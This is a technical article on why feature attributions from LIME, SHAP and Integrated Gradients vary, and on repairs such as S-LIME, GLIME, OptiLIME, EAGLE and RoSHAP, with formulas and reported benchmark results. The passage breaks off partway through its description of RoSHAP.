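# Method-specific and model-agnostic ways to make feature attributions robust

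## How feature attributions fail and where a fix can be placed

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An algorithm called an explainer takes a model and an input and gives each input feature a score, which is positive if the feature raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are the best-known explainers. Developers use the scores to debug models, and firms use them to account for decisions. But the scores can change when nothing important has changed, and researchers group the various forms of this problem under the term "robustness".

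Take a lender whose model gives a typical applicant an approval score of 0.60 and one particular applicant 0.25. The model uses three features: income, debt and missed payments. Let $a$ equal 1 when the model receives this applicant's own income and 0 when it receives a typical income instead, and let $b$ and $c$ do the same for debt and missed payments. Suppose the output for every combination is

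$$f = 0.60 + 0.05a - 0.10b - 0.20c - 0.10bc.$$

The last term lowers the output by 0.10 when debt and missed payments occur together, beyond their separate effects. An attribution has to divide this 0.10 between the two features, but nothing in the model determines how.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple linear model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its many variants, divide it into four steps:

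1. Choose the features to score: columns in a table, words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Draw random masks $z'$, strings of ones and zeros. A one keeps the feature's original value and a zero replaces it. Each mask yields a perturbed sample $z$, an altered copy of the input, and the model returns an output $f(z)$ for it.
3. Weight each perturbed sample by its closeness to the original input, and fit a linear model $g$ to the outputs.
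4. Present the coefficients of $g$ as the attribution.

The weights in the third step come from an exponential kernel,

$$\pi_x(z') = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x',z')^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x'$ is the mask of all ones, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which the user sets. With ordinary Euclidean distance between masks, $D^2$ is just the number of replaced features. At $\sigma^2 = 2$, a sample with one replaced feature gets a weight of 0.61 and a sample with three gets 0.22. LIME then looks for the linear model $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$ that minimises

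$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z')\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short with the penalty $\Omega$, which allows at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. Finding the best $K$ features exactly is intractable, so they first select features with Lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the model on the selected features by ordinary least squares.

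The loan model has only eight masks, so one can use them all. A table with thirty columns has more than a billion masks, which is why LIME draws a random subset. Ribeiro and colleagues report that using 5,000 samples for a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

### SHAP and gradient methods

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) set it out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

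$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average change feature $i$ makes over every order in which the features could be revealed. In the loan example debt costs 0.10 if it comes before missed payments and 0.20 if it comes after, so its score is −0.15. The scores always add up to the gap between the prediction and the starting value, a property called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution combines it with two further conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution rises. The exact sum needs $2^d$ values of $v$, so their Kernel SHAP estimates it with LIME's own weighted regression, dropping the penalty and swapping the exponential kernel for

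$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features kept. This kernel has no width to tune.

The three rows below show how much the kernel matters for the loan model. They all use the same applicant and all eight masks, so random sampling doesn't affect the results.

| Explainer | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | +0.050 | −0.150 | −0.250 | −0.350 |
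| LIME, $\sigma^2 = 2$ | +0.050 | −0.162 | −0.262 | −0.374 |
| LIME, $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ | +0.050 | −0.188 | −0.288 | −0.426 |

SHAP splits the shared 0.10 equally between the two features. LIME assigns each feature a fraction $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ of it, which approaches 1 as the kernel narrows.

Gradient methods work from the slope of the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the neural network's counterpart to the coefficients of a linear model, and then show why the gradient alone misleads. Their example is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient method gives the only feature no credit at all. Integrated Gradients instead adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image,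 to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the flat-region example, this method returns the full attribution of 1. Its scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. It usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, but it requires access to the network's gradients, which LIME and Kernel SHAP do not.

### Kinds of failure

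An explainer has run-to-run stability if repeating it on the same input and model gives the same attribution. Two LIME runs on the same applicant use different random masks, so their coefficients differ. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant samples carry little weight. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* They generated data with eight features from a decision tree, so that they knew which three features mattered in each region, trained a random forest on it, and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. The top three features varied from run to run. But for a forest imitating COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, 50 runs kept returning the same five features, so the severity depends on the model and the data. *S-LIME* (2021) attributes the instability to the random samples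 and adds that the Lasso step makes spurious selections more likely. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two measures of the instability and tried LIME on credit-risk data. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline and step count has no random step, so repeated runs give the same attribution.

It does not escape the next one. Input robustness means that a slight change to the input, one that leaves the prediction alone, also leaves the attribution roughly alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a measure of it in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. For an explainer $\Phi$ they search a small neighbourhood of $x$ for the worst ratio of change in attribution to change in input:

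$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|y-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

LIME and SHAP explanations were stable on a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points on a small neural network. In one image test, a barely visible alteration moved the network's confidence in "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307, while the gradient map changed beyond recognition. LIME and SHAP were less stable overall than the gradient methods. Some of LIME's instability must be run-to-run noise, though, since two runs on the same input disagree, and dividing that disagreement by a tiny $\|x-y\|$ inflates it. The measure also doesn't settle how stable an explanation should be when the model itself is unstable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on the purpose, since someone debugging the model may want the explanation to reflect every quirk, whereas someone studying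 the phenomenon behind the data wants only what holds across the neighbourhood. The choice of metric is still disputed. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) call for one that exposes the explainer's weaknesses rather than the network's.

Retraining changes the model itself. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 models that shared their training data and differed only in random seed. On a fixed test set, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order in the SHAP ranking, and the order of the worst pair flipped about half the time. Correlated features are the likely cause. If debt and missed payments rise and fall together, one training run may rely on the first and the next run on the second, with hardly any effect on accuracy. A correct attribution then has to change with the model, so this instability is not the explainer's fault.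 *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) separates variation due to the model from variation due to the explainer. SHAP is deterministic for logistic regression, so any variation in its scores between retrained models comes from the models, while LIME adds variance of its own. The distinction is of little help to the refused applicant. As *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out, replacing a tree-based model with a linear one that classifies a person identically can alter what that person would need to change to get a different decision.

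Changing a method's settings has a similar effect without any retraining, as the kernel width did in the table above. Zhang and colleagues found that LIME also depends on the spread of its perturbed samples. With the default spread, it picked out the features that divided the whole data set into regions. With a tenth of that spread, at the one point where they tried it, LIME recovered the features that mattered locally. Integrated Gradients is sensitive to its baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature scores one half, and with (1, 0), the second feature scores 1 and the first scores 0. They regard both results as correct answers to different questions. They object when a researcher fails to state the baseline, or presents an attribution as canonical although it depends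 on such a setting.

The last failure is deliberate. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that a dishonest firm could show auditors a model as accurate as the original, with explanations that hide its bias. Replacing features one by one to create perturbed samples produces impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years at the same employer, and a model can detect such cases. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that uses this to make a model discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and Kernel SHAP feed it. Using more samples does not help, because they all go to the same manipulated model.

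### Faithfulness

An attribution needs to be faithful as well as stable. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model relies on. A lender could remove most of these instabilities by sending every refused applicant the same scores, which would not change after a rerun, a small change in income or retraining. But those scores would be worthless because they would not be faithful.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, put numbers on both properties. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a radius $r$ of the input,

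$$\max_{\|y-x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f,y) - \Phi(f,x)\|,$$

and a constant attribution scores a perfect zero. Their infidelity compares the change in output that the attribution implies with the change that occurs when one subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\right].$$

Suppose the standard letter attributes −0.25 to missed payments, and one recipient's payment record is identical to the typical one. Replacing that record with the typical one changes nothing, so the squared error for this perturbation is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, which infidelity detects and max-sensitivity misses.

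The definition of infidelity also leaves open which perturbations to use. For the original applicant, undoing the debt alone raises the score by 0.20, undoing the missed payments alone raises it by 0.30, and undoing both raises it by 0.40. No pair of additive attributions fits all three changes. Attributions of −0.20 and −0.30 are exact for the single changes but predict a rise of 0.50 for the double one, so the choice of perturbations partly determines which attributions have the lowest infidelity.

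Stability and faithfulness can still improve together, though neither guarantees the other. Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing, which averages the attributions of nearby inputs, can lower both sensitivity and infidelity. In the decision-tree experiment of Zhang and colleagues, LIME in several regions kept favouring the three features that split the data over the three that mattered locally, so making its attributions more repeatable would not have corrected them.

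### Where a fix can go

A fix can be placed inside the explainer. *S-LIME*, for example, keeps LIME's general design and adds a statistical procedure to determine how many perturbed samples a stable explanation requires. Such a fix can address the cause of a failure directly if that cause is known.

A fix can also modify the explainer's output and leave the explainer unchanged. Yeh and colleagues' smoothing method computes attributions at many points around the input and takes a weighted average. It works with any explainer that returns a list of scores, but it has to run that explainer many times.

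A developer who controls the model can change the model instead. Mishra and colleagues list three methods from Dombrowski and colleagues for making a neural network's explanations more stable: training with weight decay, which keeps the network's parameters small; using smoother activation functions; and penalising the curvature of the learned function. Explanations can also differ between equally accurate models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining several models into an ensemble, and reports that the explanations of such ensembles agree more closely. An outside auditor, or a customer who only queries the model, has none of these options.

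Finally, one can leave the model and explainer unchanged and test the explanation separately. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compute a robustness score by averaging an attribution's consistency over a neighbourhood of realistic variants of the input. Users can then decide from this score whether to rely on the attribution.

The term "model-agnostic" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Ribeiro and colleagues apply it to explainers. LIME is model-agnostic in this sense because it treats the model as a black box and needs only its inputs and outputs. Other writers apply the term loosely to fixes that work with many explainers. One meaning can easily apply without the other. For example, a better sampling rule for LIME works for both random forests and neural networks, but it doesn't help Integrated Gradients, which draws no samples,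 so it is a method-specific fix to a model-agnostic explainer. Averaging the output of Integrated Gradients over nearby inputs is a general-purpose fix applied to an explainer that works only on models with gradients.

Sarpong and Commey match the main failures of attribution methods with structural remedies and conclude that "none of those fixes is method-agnostic." But smoothing of the kind Yeh and colleagues propose suggests that a single fix can give many explainers at least some robustness. When each approach serves users better depends on how it affects faithfulness, what resources it takes to run and evaluate, and whether anyone adopts it.

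## Two repairs inside LIME: S-LIME and GLIME

LIME gives different attributions on repeated runs because it draws its masks at random. Drawing more masks can reduce this variation, but a user cannot know in advance how many are enough, and under some settings almost none of the masks influence the result. S-LIME (2021) determines the number of masks while it runs. GLIME (2023) changes which masks LIME draws. Both are method-specific fixes because they alter LIME's own steps.

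### How S-LIME chooses a sample size

Zhou, Hooker and Wang, who proposed the method in *S-LIME*, concentrate on the Lasso step, where LIME selects the few features it will show. They solve the Lasso with a version of least angle regression, which admits features one at a time:

1. Every coefficient starts at zero. The residual, meaning the part of the model's output that the linear fit does not yet account for, is therefore the whole output, measured from its average.
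2. The feature most correlated with the residual enters, and its coefficient grows.
3. As the coefficient grows, that correlation shrinks. Once another feature is equally correlated with the residual, it enters too, and both coefficients move together.
4. The process continues until the required number of features have entered. A coefficient that falls back to zero drops out.

Early choices are fragile because the residual still contains the effects of every feature that has not yet entered. Zhou and colleagues show this with independent features and the noiseless output $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$. With 1,000 samples, $x_3$ entered before $x_2$ in roughly 20% of runs.

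S-LIME adds a statistical test to each choice. For every feature $j$ that has not yet entered, the algorithm computes

$$\hat c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,x_{tj},$$

where $r_t$ is the residual for sample $t$ and $x_{tj}$ is the standardised value of the feature. Ordinary LIME admits the feature with the largest absolute value and moves on. S-LIME takes the top two, $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, and checks whether the leader would probably still lead if one drew all $n$ samples again. By the central limit theorem the gap between them is approximately normal, with variance $s^2/n$, where $s^2$ is the variance of $r_t(x_{t1}-x_{t2})$. A fresh run would add just as much noise of its own, which doubles the variance, so the leader passes only if

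$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}}.$$

For a 5% risk of reversal, $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645. When the gap is too small, it corresponds to some lower value $Z_p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that a fresh run would reverse the order. Since this value grows with the square root of the number of samples, the number needed is

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2.$$

Suppose LIME has drawn 1,000 samples and $Z_p$ is 0.84, so about one fresh run in five would put the other feature first. Then $n' = 1{,}000 \times (1.645/0.84)^2$, or about 3,800. The algorithm can keep its 1,000 samples, query the model another 2,800 times and restart the selection. If the gap is narrower in the larger sample, the test fails again and $n$ rises further.

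Because the gap is squared, halving it quadruples the number of samples needed. If debt and missed payments had exactly equal effects on a loan score, no number of samples would separate them. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a ceiling, $n_{max}$. When $n'$ exceeds it, S-LIME draws $n_{max}$ samples and completes the selection without any tests, so the explanation has no statistical support for its choices between features with nearly equal effects.

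Even below the ceiling, the guarantee is limited because each test takes the earlier choices as given and compares only two candidates. If five independent tests in a row only just passed at the 5% level, a fresh run would reproduce all five choices with probability $0.95^5$, or about 77%. Zhou and colleagues describe a correction that compares the leader with every remaining feature, but they consider it too conservative and saw no loss of performance without it.

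### What the S-LIME experiments found

Zhou and colleagues measured run-to-run stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. Two five-feature lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores order within a list, so they computed it separately for the top feature, the top two and so on up to five. They ran each explainer 20 times per case and averaged the index over all pairs of runs. LIME used 1,000 samples throughout.

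One set of experiments used a random forest of 500 trees trained on a breast cancer data set with 569 cases and 30 features. The other used a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from intensive-care records. The network receives 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. The maximum was 10,000 samples for the breast cancer model and 100,000 for the sepsis network.

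| Data | LIME, top feature | S-LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, one case | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Breast cancer, mean of 50 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis, one patient | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis, mean of 50 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

For the single breast cancer case, LIME always ranked the same two features highest, so a score of 0.61 means that about fifteen of the twenty runs put one of them first and five put the other first. S-LIME removed that disagreement. Its runs produced only two distinct explanations, which differ only in the fifth feature, and its top-five score of 0.85 fits a split of about fourteen runs to six. The two features competing for fifth place have nearly equal influence on the model around that case, so S-LIME reaches the ceiling before it can separate them.

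The averages over 50 cases are a better guide than the single cases. On breast cancer data, LIME was already fairly stable, and S-LIME raised the top-five score by only 0.04. The gains were large on the sepsis network, where LIME had been estimating 600 coefficients from 1,000 samples. Having too few samples plainly caused the instability there, and adding more nearly eliminated it. The type of model also mattered. For a support-vector machine trained on the breast cancer data, LIME's top-five score in one case was 0.18, and S-LIME reached only 0.67 even with the sample limit raised to 100,000.

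None of this tests whether the stable explanations are correct. One experiment could have, because it explained a known function whose slopes at the chosen point can be calculated. Two of the slopes are 10.9 and 11.3, and another two are 5.0 and 5.2, so LIME can confuse the features within each pair. S-LIME returned the same features every time, but the published scores measure only whether the runs agree with each other, not whether they match the slopes. For the sepsis network, Zhou and colleagues caution that a linear model with a few features may approximate a recurrent network poorly.

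S-LIME also addresses only one of the three sources of uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues had identified in LIME, the variance due to sampling. The user's choice of settings and the variability of the model itself remain. For one patient in the breast cancer data, for example, S-LIME selected different features for the support-vector machine than for a neural network. Zhou and colleagues call their technique "orthogonal" to work on models built to deceive explainers.

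### Stability against local fit

One of the settings that S-LIME leaves to the user, the kernel width, directly affects stability. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) explain in *OptiLIME* that a wider kernel makes LIME more stable but worsens the local fit. Stability improves because regression coefficients are more certain when the data are more spread out. The fit worsens because a straight line approximates a curve well near the point where it touches and badly further away. On a one-dimensional toy model, they found that as the width grew, stability rose and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit reproduces, fell.

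OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically. The user sets a target for $R^2$, say 0.9, and a search finds the widest kernel that meets it, which should also be the most stable. Visani and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts death over twenty years from 79 clinical features. The search chose a narrower kernel for one of their two subjects, probably because the model curves more sharply around that person, and this made the explanations less stable. The searches took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop.

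The compromise is necessary only when the number and placement of the samples are fixed. Zhou and colleagues object that OptiLIME doesn't improve stability at a given kernel width, whereas drawing more samples does. GLIME is based on the idea that one can also place the same number of samples better.

### Why LIME's samples can carry almost no weight

For images, LIME's software fits the linear model by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. It looks for the coefficients $v$ that minimise

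$$\sum_{z'} \pi(z')\big(f(z) - v^{\top}z'\big)^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2,$$

with $\lambda = 1$ by default. The features are superpixels, the patches of similar pixels that a mask keeps or replaces. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace LIME's instability to the weights $\pi(z')$ in this sum.

LIME keeps or removes each superpixel with equal probability, so for an image with 20 superpixels, a typical mask removes ten. With Euclidean distance and a kernel width of $\sigma = 1$, that mask's weight is $e^{-10}$, about 0.00005. The weights of 1,000 random masks add up to only about 0.5 on average, and more than half of that comes from the roughly 2% of masks that remove five superpixels or fewer.

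The penalty then influences the fit more than the data do. In a regression with a single feature, a total weight of 0.5 against a penalty of 1 would shrink the coefficient to a third of its unpenalized size. The fit also depends on the twenty or so masks that happen to fall near the original image, which differ from run to run. At a width of 0.25, removing one superpixel cuts the weight to $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth, and a random mask has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of removing so few.

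Visani and colleagues had noticed part of this three years earlier. The penalty exists to cope with noisy data, but LIME's data contain no noise because every output comes straight from the model. They found that with a narrow kernel the penalty dominated and pushed the coefficients towards zero, and they recommended dropping it. Tan and colleagues tested the effects of both the weights and the penalty on images. Removing the weights made LIME considerably more stable when the kernel was narrow. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because with nearly all weights close to zero the regression has too little information to determine the coefficients. The weights are therefore the main cause of the instability, and the penalty adds to it.

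### How GLIME changes the sampling

Weighting a sample by $\pi$ has the same effect, in the long run, as drawing it $\pi$ times as often. GLIME therefore moves the weights into the sampling distribution. If LIME draws masks from a distribution $P$, GLIME draws them from

$$\tilde P(z') = \frac{\pi(z')\,P(z')}{\sum_{u}\pi(u)\,P(u)}$$

and gives each one a weight of 1. For LIME's exponential kernel this works out very simply. Each superpixel stays in the image, independently of the others, with probability

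$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

At $\sigma = 1$ the probability of keeping each superpixel is 0.73, so a typical mask over 20 superpixels removes five or six instead of ten. A thousand masks now have a total weight of 1,000, and the penalty has little effect. Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. It converges faster than LIME, and they prove that it converges to the same explanation.

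The GLIME experiments used 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and two image classifiers, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer. Each explanation was computed with ten random seeds, and the Jaccard index measured how much the top 20 superpixels overlapped between runs. With a width of 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. LIME's $R^2$ was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5, and GLIME's was higher. Film reviews classified by a language model showed the same pattern.

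Tan and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 0.998 for GLIME-Binomial with 1,024 samples at the narrowest width, $\sigma = 0.25$, against 0.772 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.661 at $\sigma = 5$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, however, the formula keeps each superpixel with a probability of about 0.9999999. Among 1,024 masks over 20 superpixels, the expected total number of removals is 0.002, so almost every run would consist of 1,024 queries of the unaltered image. Such data contain no information about which superpixels matter, and a ridge fit to them gives every superpixel the same score. If the software follows the formula, some of the near-perfect agreement arises because runs return the same uninformative scores.

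GLIME's other versions also change what the scores measure. GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of masking parts of it, so its samples cluster around the original. LIME's samples for ImageNet lay much further away, at a distance of about 0.7 times the length of the image vector. They also depended on what replaced a missing superpixel. When Tan and colleagues switched between six replacements, such as black, white and the superpixel's own average colour, LIME's agreement on the top superpixel stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. GLIME-Gauss needs no replacement, and its Jaccard index stayed between about 0.87 and 0.92 at every width and sample size in the same comparison. But its scores describe how the model responds to slight noise, while LIME's describe what happens when parts of the picture disappear, which may well be what a user cares about.

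Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, with ten participants in each of two experiments. When the classifier was right, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and GLIME averaged 3.37 against LIME's 2.96. When it was wrong, they rated how much the explanation helped them see why, and GLIME averaged 3.42 against LIME's 2.33. The difference on errors is sizeable for such a small group. It is evidence that people found the explanations helpful, but a classifier may rely on something no participant would find intuitive.

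### What the sample bounds prove

Tan and colleagues support the experiments with bounds on the number of samples. Let $\epsilon$ be the permitted distance between an explanation and its long-run limit, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of exceeding it. Leaving out constant factors, their proofs show that the following numbers suffice:

$$n_{\text{LIME}} \sim \epsilon^{-2}\,d^5\,2^{4d}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{GLIME-Binomial}} \sim \epsilon^{-2}\,d^5\,e^{4/\sigma^2}\log\frac{4d}{\delta}.$$

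The body of the paper states a looser bound for LIME, with $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$, but the appendix proves the tighter one. Under the tighter bound, the two methods' bounds differ by a factor of $2^{4d}$, or about $10^{24}$ for 20 superpixels. This factor appears because the average weight of a random mask can be as low as about $2^{-d}$ when the kernel is narrow.

Each bound gives a sufficient number of samples, but fewer might also be enough, so the bounds alone don't establish Tan and colleagues' conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME. The bounds are also far larger than the sample counts needed in practice. For 20 superpixels, $\sigma = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, GLIME's bound is about $10^{11}$ samples before constants, although a few hundred gave repeatable results in the experiments. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the factor $e^{4/\sigma^2}$ alone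 is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, which is consistent with masks drawn at this width almost never removing anything.

A different bound shows how much depends on the settings. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analysed LIME's image software with its default distance, which is not Euclidean but cosine distance. A mask that removes $s$ of $d$ superpixels then has the weight

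$$\exp\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where the width $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. Removing half the superpixels leaves a weight of 0.50, and removing 19 out of 20 still leaves 0.008. A thousand masks therefore have a total weight of several hundred, and Garreau and Mardaoui treat the penalty as negligible. The number of samples in their bound for LIME without the penalty grows as $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$. That is steep, but it has no exponential factor in $d$.

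Tan and colleagues kept LIME's default kernel width of 0.25 but replaced its default distance with Euclidean, citing the original LIME paper's recommendation for images. Their most dramatic comparison is therefore with a non-default LIME. Their diagnosis is correct for that configuration and matters for anyone who uses Euclidean distance with a narrow kernel, but it doesn't show that LIME has the same problem with its default settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) offers some evidence that image explanations can be quite repeatable without repair. Ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held constant, ranked the ten strongest superpixels with an average concordance of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two variants that fill the gaps with realistic content scored lower, at 0.852 and 0.723.

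### Later comparisons and successors

Newer work uses both methods mainly as baselines, and S-LIME has done fairly well in that role. *ITL-LIME* (2025) builds its explanations from real cases borrowed from a related data set. In one of its settings, S-LIME's average Jaccard index was 0.971 against LIME's 0.790, and in another it was 0.988 against 0.870. ITL-LIME scored a perfect 1 throughout.

GLIME's results are more mixed. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) compares GLIME with LIME and the paper's own method, EAGLE, on four tabular data sets and two image sets. Each explanation used 500 queries, and the scores are the average agreement on the top five features over 50 cases per data set.

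| Data | LIME | GLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.635 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.546 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.559 | 0.822 |
| Magic (gamma-ray telescope) | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.785 |
| MNIST digits | 0.733 | 0.519 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.920 | 0.825 |

GLIME was the most stable of the three on ImageNet, the data for which Tan and colleagues had developed it, and less stable than plain LIME everywhere else. The kernel width probably explains much of the tabular result. Chugh and colleagues followed LIME's usual rule for tables and set it to $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. A mask that replaces half the features then has a weight of about 0.41 however many features there are. GLIME therefore has no vanishing weights to correct, and drawing the samples closer together makes the coefficients less certain because the samples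 vary less. The kernel width can't explain everything, since Chugh and colleagues report the same rule for their image experiments, where GLIME did very well on one set and badly on the other.

Still, the broad pattern matches that of S-LIME, which helped a lot on the sepsis network and little on the breast cancer data. Such a repair helps when the cause it targets is present, and a user can often check for that cause beforehand. Adding up LIME's weights shows whether the penalty will outweigh the data, and a significance test on the top two features shows whether the sample is too small. These checks depend on knowledge of the method's internals, so a fix that uses only the finished scores cannot perform them.

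Other comparisons disagree about how unstable LIME is. *ABLE* (2025), which fits its local model to pairs of points found by an adversarial search, reports average Jaccard scores of 0.903 for GLIME and 0.878 for LIME. For a neural network trained on Covertype, a data set of forest types, both were highly unstable, and GLIME was slightly worse, at 0.273 against 0.311. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network on eight tabular data sets, also including Covertype, and found that LIME's stability was at least 0.98 on every one. They measured stability by the cosine similarity between whole lists of scores, which barely changes when two features with nearly equal scores swap places, whereas such a swap can change which features make a top-five list. This left GLIME almost no room to improve stability on their measure, but it raised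 $R^2$ on all eight data sets, for instance from 0.527 to 0.825 on breast cancer data. Some of this gain may only reflect a smaller neighbourhood, where a straight line fits more easily.

Implementations differ as well. DLIME, another variant, replaces LIME's random samples with clusters of training data, so repeated runs should agree exactly. They did for Bouyahia and Kalogeratos and in *ITL-LIME*, but Chugh and colleagues report a Jaccard index of only 0.121 for DLIME on German Credit. Something other than the sampling must have varied between those runs, so the GLIME scores from the same experiments warrant some caution. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also describe an "sLIME" that adjusts the kernel width, whereas the published S-LIME adjusts the number of samples, so their sLIME scores are weak evidence about S-LIME.

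EAGLE continues the line of thought behind both repairs. S-LIME draws more samples until a choice is safe, and GLIME draws them nearer the input, but neither uses the results so far to decide where to look next. EAGLE fits a Bayesian linear model, which keeps track of how uncertain its coefficients are, and repeatedly picks the candidates $z$ with the highest value of

$$\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz,$$

where $V$ represents the remaining uncertainty. A candidate scores well if it is close to the input and lies in a direction about which the fit is still unsure. If the model is close to linear in the neighbourhood, and the samples cover every direction well enough, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. The selection takes time, though. On COMPAS, 500 queries took 8.16 seconds with EAGLE, 0.16 with GLIME and 0.11 with LIME. At LIME's rate one could draw some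 40,000 ordinary samples in EAGLE's eight seconds, so the method makes most sense when each query to the model is slow or costs money.

All of these methods still explain the model with a linear fit, and Knab and colleagues still list fidelity, along with stability, as a problem for LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the linear fit with a small neural decision tree, which has gradual splits instead of sharp ones. On California house prices, this raised $R^2$ to 0.960, compared with 0.297 for LIME and 0.465 for GLIME. Better sampling could not have closed that gap, because the linear fit caused it. However, the more flexible tree was less repeatable, with a stability of 0.816 on a set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.980 for LIME. The better fit therefore brought back some of the instability that S-LIME and GLIME were designed to remove.

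## Repairs for SHAP and Integrated Gradients

S-LIME and GLIME reduce the randomness inside an explainer. Two repairs from 2026 address instability that remains when the explainer has no random step. RoSHAP deals with SHAP rankings that shift when a developer retrains the model, and entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients (ERIG) deals with attribution maps that change when faint noise is added to an image.

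### How RoSHAP ranks features

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, begin with a leukaemia data set of 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements. They trained a classifier on each of three random splits. All three classified their test samples perfectly, but SHAP's top three genes differed substantially between them. A laboratory choosing genes for expensive follow-up tests would want to know which ones keep coming up, so RoSHAP repeats the whole procedure:

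1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many rows as the data set but picks them with replacement. It contains about 63% of the original rows, some more than once.
2. Train a new model on this sample.
3. Compute SHAP scores for the rows left out.
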